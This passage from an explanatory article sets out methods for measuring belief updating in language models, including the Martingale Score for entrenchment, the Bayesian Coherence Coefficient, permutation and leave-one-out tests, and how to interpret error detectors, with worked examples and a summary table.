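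$$M=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar{\Delta})(b_i-\bar{b})}{\sum_i(b_i-\bar{b})^2}$$

Here is the calculation for four questions, where the average initial belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0:

| Initial belief | Final belief | Change | Initial belief minus 0.5 | Product of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
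| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.07 and the squared differences from 0.5 add up to 0.20, so the score is 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. Every belief moved further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative score would mean that beliefs tended to move back towards 0.5.

They calculated the score for six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains:

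- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket
- opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments
- decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had positive entrenchment scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. The scores are per reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long trace. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained to write long reasoning traces, was more resistant than the others, so the averages may overstate entrenchment in current models.

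All three exceptions came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. Entrenchment should have been strongest there, yet the scores were negative, so the score may not directly measure stubbornness.

He and colleagues checked whether entrenchment goes with worse answers by comparing the size of the Martingale Score with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts worse than always answering 0.5. He and colleagues describe the link as present in all setups, but they say in their limitations section that they did not demonstrate it for paper reviews. The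 link is also a correlation across setups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

### What else can change the Martingale Score

Measurement noise lowers the score. If an examiner reads an initial belief as 0.1 too high, the change to the final belief will look 0.1 too small. Let *V* be the variance of the true initial beliefs and *N* the variance of random errors in measuring them. If those errors are independent of the final readings, the measured score is

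$$M_{\text{measured}}=\frac{MV-N}{V+N}$$

In the example, *V* is 0.05. Errors with a typical size of 0.1 make *N* equal to 0.01, which cuts the score from 0.35 to about 0.13. A perfect Bayesian would appear to score −0.17. Such noise can hide entrenchment or create a negative score, but it can't explain a positive one.

Initial hedging has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has good reason to put one claim at 0.9 and another at 0.1, but cautiously starts at 0.7 and 0.3. If it moves to 0.9 and 0.1 after reasoning, its score is 0.2/0.2 = 1, even though the reasoning only corrected its initial caution. To distinguish hedging from entrenchment, the examiner needs to know which claims turned out to be true. If 90% of the claims that the model first put at 0.7 are true, the later increase was justified. In forecasting, higher scores are associated with worse accuracy, which is some evidence that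 hedging doesn't fully explain them.

The score is harder to interpret when reasoning adds no evidence, as in these experiments, where the models didn't search for anything between steps. An ideal reasoner wouldn't change its belief at all. A real one may learn something by working through an argument, but if this predictably makes it more confident, its first belief was too cautious or its later belief is too extreme. A positive score therefore indicates a fault. A score of zero doesn't rule one out, because a belief that moves up or down at random, without justification, can also score zero.

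The score misses conservatism, even in the extreme case where a model ignores all evidence. Such a model scores zero because its beliefs never change. A model that makes every update half as large as it should be also scores zero, provided that its initial beliefs are accurate.

He et al. measured beliefs by having a judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning steps and give its own probability after each one, so the scores may also partly reflect how the judge responds to arguments. The judge's estimates correlated at 0.88 with one human rater's on 20 problems and at 0.72 with another's on 18, which suggests that they are reasonable but doesn't rule out a bias shared by the judge and the raters.

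The judge also received all the steps at once and was told to use only the current and earlier ones at each point. If the later steps still influenced its ratings, the score could rise. Suppose an unbiased reasoner starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1. A judge influenced by the ending might rate the starting belief as 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The measured changes would be +0.3 and −0.3, each in the direction the initial belief already leaned, so the reasoner would appear entrenched. Revealing the steps to the judge one at a time would prevent this.

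### Comparing updates with the evidence

The Martingale Score doesn't use the content of the evidence. If the examiner knows how strong each item is, a more direct check is whether stronger items produce larger updates. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which Imran and colleagues introduced, is the correlation between the update Bayes' theorem requires and the one the model makes:

$$\text{BCC}=\text{correlation}\left(\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\;\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

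Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two rival claims and *x* is the evidence. The first term is the log-likelihood ratio, and the second is the change in log-odds.

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a coefficient of 0.739, which looks fairly good, but its updates rose by only 0.457 for each unit that Bayes' theorem required. The well example shows how misleading even a perfect correlation can be. The updates are in decibans:

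| Reader | Each complaint | Laboratory result | Total | Final probability | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | +3 | −10 | −4 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes every update half as large | +1.5 | −5 | −2 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adds 3 to every update | +6 | −7 | +5 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

The last reader makes a priority error despite a perfect correlation and slope. Reporting the average difference between actual and required updates, here +3 decibans, would reveal the error.

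Because Imran and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model, a model that overrates gossip and updates accordingly would get a perfect coefficient. To detect that error, the examiner needs estimates of the evidence's strength that don't depend on the model.

Games can supply likelihood ratios. In one of the games Sobotka and colleagues studied, the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. If one type plays a certain move 80% of the time and the other 40%, seeing that move has a likelihood ratio of 2. They calculated the coefficient after each round for the models' stated beliefs and for beliefs read with probes. Both coefficients declined over time, and the one for probed beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama 3.1 70B, updates to the probed beliefs were about the right size at first but later became too small, so a short test would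 have missed the decline.

### Rerunning the case

If the examiner can rerun the system, a *permutation test* compares its answers to the same items in different orders, as in the previous section. Take the reader from the first section who halves the weight of everything earlier whenever a new item arrives. The two complaints are interchangeable, so the six possible orders give only three answers:

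| Position of the laboratory result | Probability of contamination |
|---|---|
| First | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.43 |
| Third | 0.14 |

The result has more influence the later it appears, which is a recency effect. The comparison needs the same baseline for random variation as before. For an agent, the examiner should also replay the recorded documents, because a new search might return different evidence.

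*Leave-one-out influence* is the change in a model's answer when the examiner removes one item of evidence. It can reveal a priority error that appears in every order. For a Bayesian reading about the well, the results are:

| Item removed | Probability of contamination | Item's influence (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | |
| One complaint | 0.17 | +3 |
| Laboratory result | 0.80 | −10 |

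The influences and strengths of the items are both measured in log-odds, so the examiner can compare the influences with the ratings from the first procedure. If removing a complaint has more effect than removing the laboratory result, the model gives more weight to the weaker item.

Redundant items can hide each other's effect. If the second neighbour only repeats the first, a reader who recognises this will give contamination a probability of 0.17, as in the first section. Removing one complaint changes nothing, because the other carries the same information. Each complaint therefore appears to have no influence, yet removing both lowers the probability to 0.09. The examiner should remove items as a group when they have a common origin or make the same argument.

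This problem also affects the GroupQA result. If several documents made the same argument, removing any one of them might have had little effect on the answer, even if the argument decided it. A model that named one of those documents could have been marked wrong despite identifying the decisive argument.

Items that are useful only together cause the opposite problem. Suppose the laboratory report describes "sample 17" and a separate sheet identifies sample 17 as coming from this well. Removing either document makes the result useless, so each is credited with the full effect, and adding their influences would count that effect twice. Testing each item alone as well as removing it helps reveal both problems, because a redundant item has an effect alone, while an item that depends on another has little or none.

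Removing an item also shortens the prompt and moves later items forward, which could change the answer. The examiner can replace the item with neutral text of the same length, or repeat the removal with the items in several orders.

### How often a warning is right

A developer who checks thousands of outputs will probably use an automatic detector, and its warnings need interpreting too. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real errors it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound outputs it leaves alone. Suppose 15% of outputs contain a priority error, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

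| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority error | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| No priority error | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 205 flags are correct, or about 59%. If 2% of outputs contained an error, about 14% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which has to be combined with the prior odds of an error.

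The raw number of flags is also a poor estimate of how common errors are. Here the detector flags 20.5% of outputs, although only 15% contain an error. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate is

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.205+0.9-1}{0.8+0.9-1}=0.15$$

Liu and colleagues report results for a related task, deciding whether documents both support and contradict a claim. On their 2,293 test cases, Gemini-3.5-Flash had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In the subset of contested questions, 82% of cases contained a conflict, and about 96% of the model's flags were correct, though its specificity was only 84%. If 15% of cases contained a conflict and the error rates stayed the same, only about half of its flags would be correct.

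The labels used to measure a detector can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 apparent errors and attributed 28 to incorrect or noisy labels. The figures also cover only conflict detection. A detector of priority errors would have to judge the strength of the evidence as well, so the examiner should measure its error rates separately, on cases where people have established which evidence is stronger.

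The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with blind ratings | One output and its source documents | A conclusion that goes against the stronger evidence | The cause, and whether the error would recur |
| ConflictScore | One output and its source documents | Claims that some documents support and others contradict | Differences in the strength of sources |
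| Labels on a reasoning trace | One trace, and a way to check its steps | Visible commitment to a wrong answer | Commitment that the text doesn't show, and how much harm it did |
| The model's own explanation | One output and a follow-up question | Possible influences to investigate | Most of the actual influences, in the GroupQA test |
| Martingale Score | Beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions | Changes that the initial belief predicts | Stubbornness, uniformly small updates, and the difference between entrenchment and hedging |
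| Bayesian Coherence Coefficient | Beliefs before and after many items of known strength | Updates that don't follow the strength of the evidence | Updates that are all too small, too large or shifted in one direction |
| Permutation test | Reruns with the evidence reordered | Order effects | Errors that are the same in every order |
| Leave-one-out influence | Reruns with items removed | Weak items that have more influence than strong ones | The influence of redundant items, unless the examiner removes them together |
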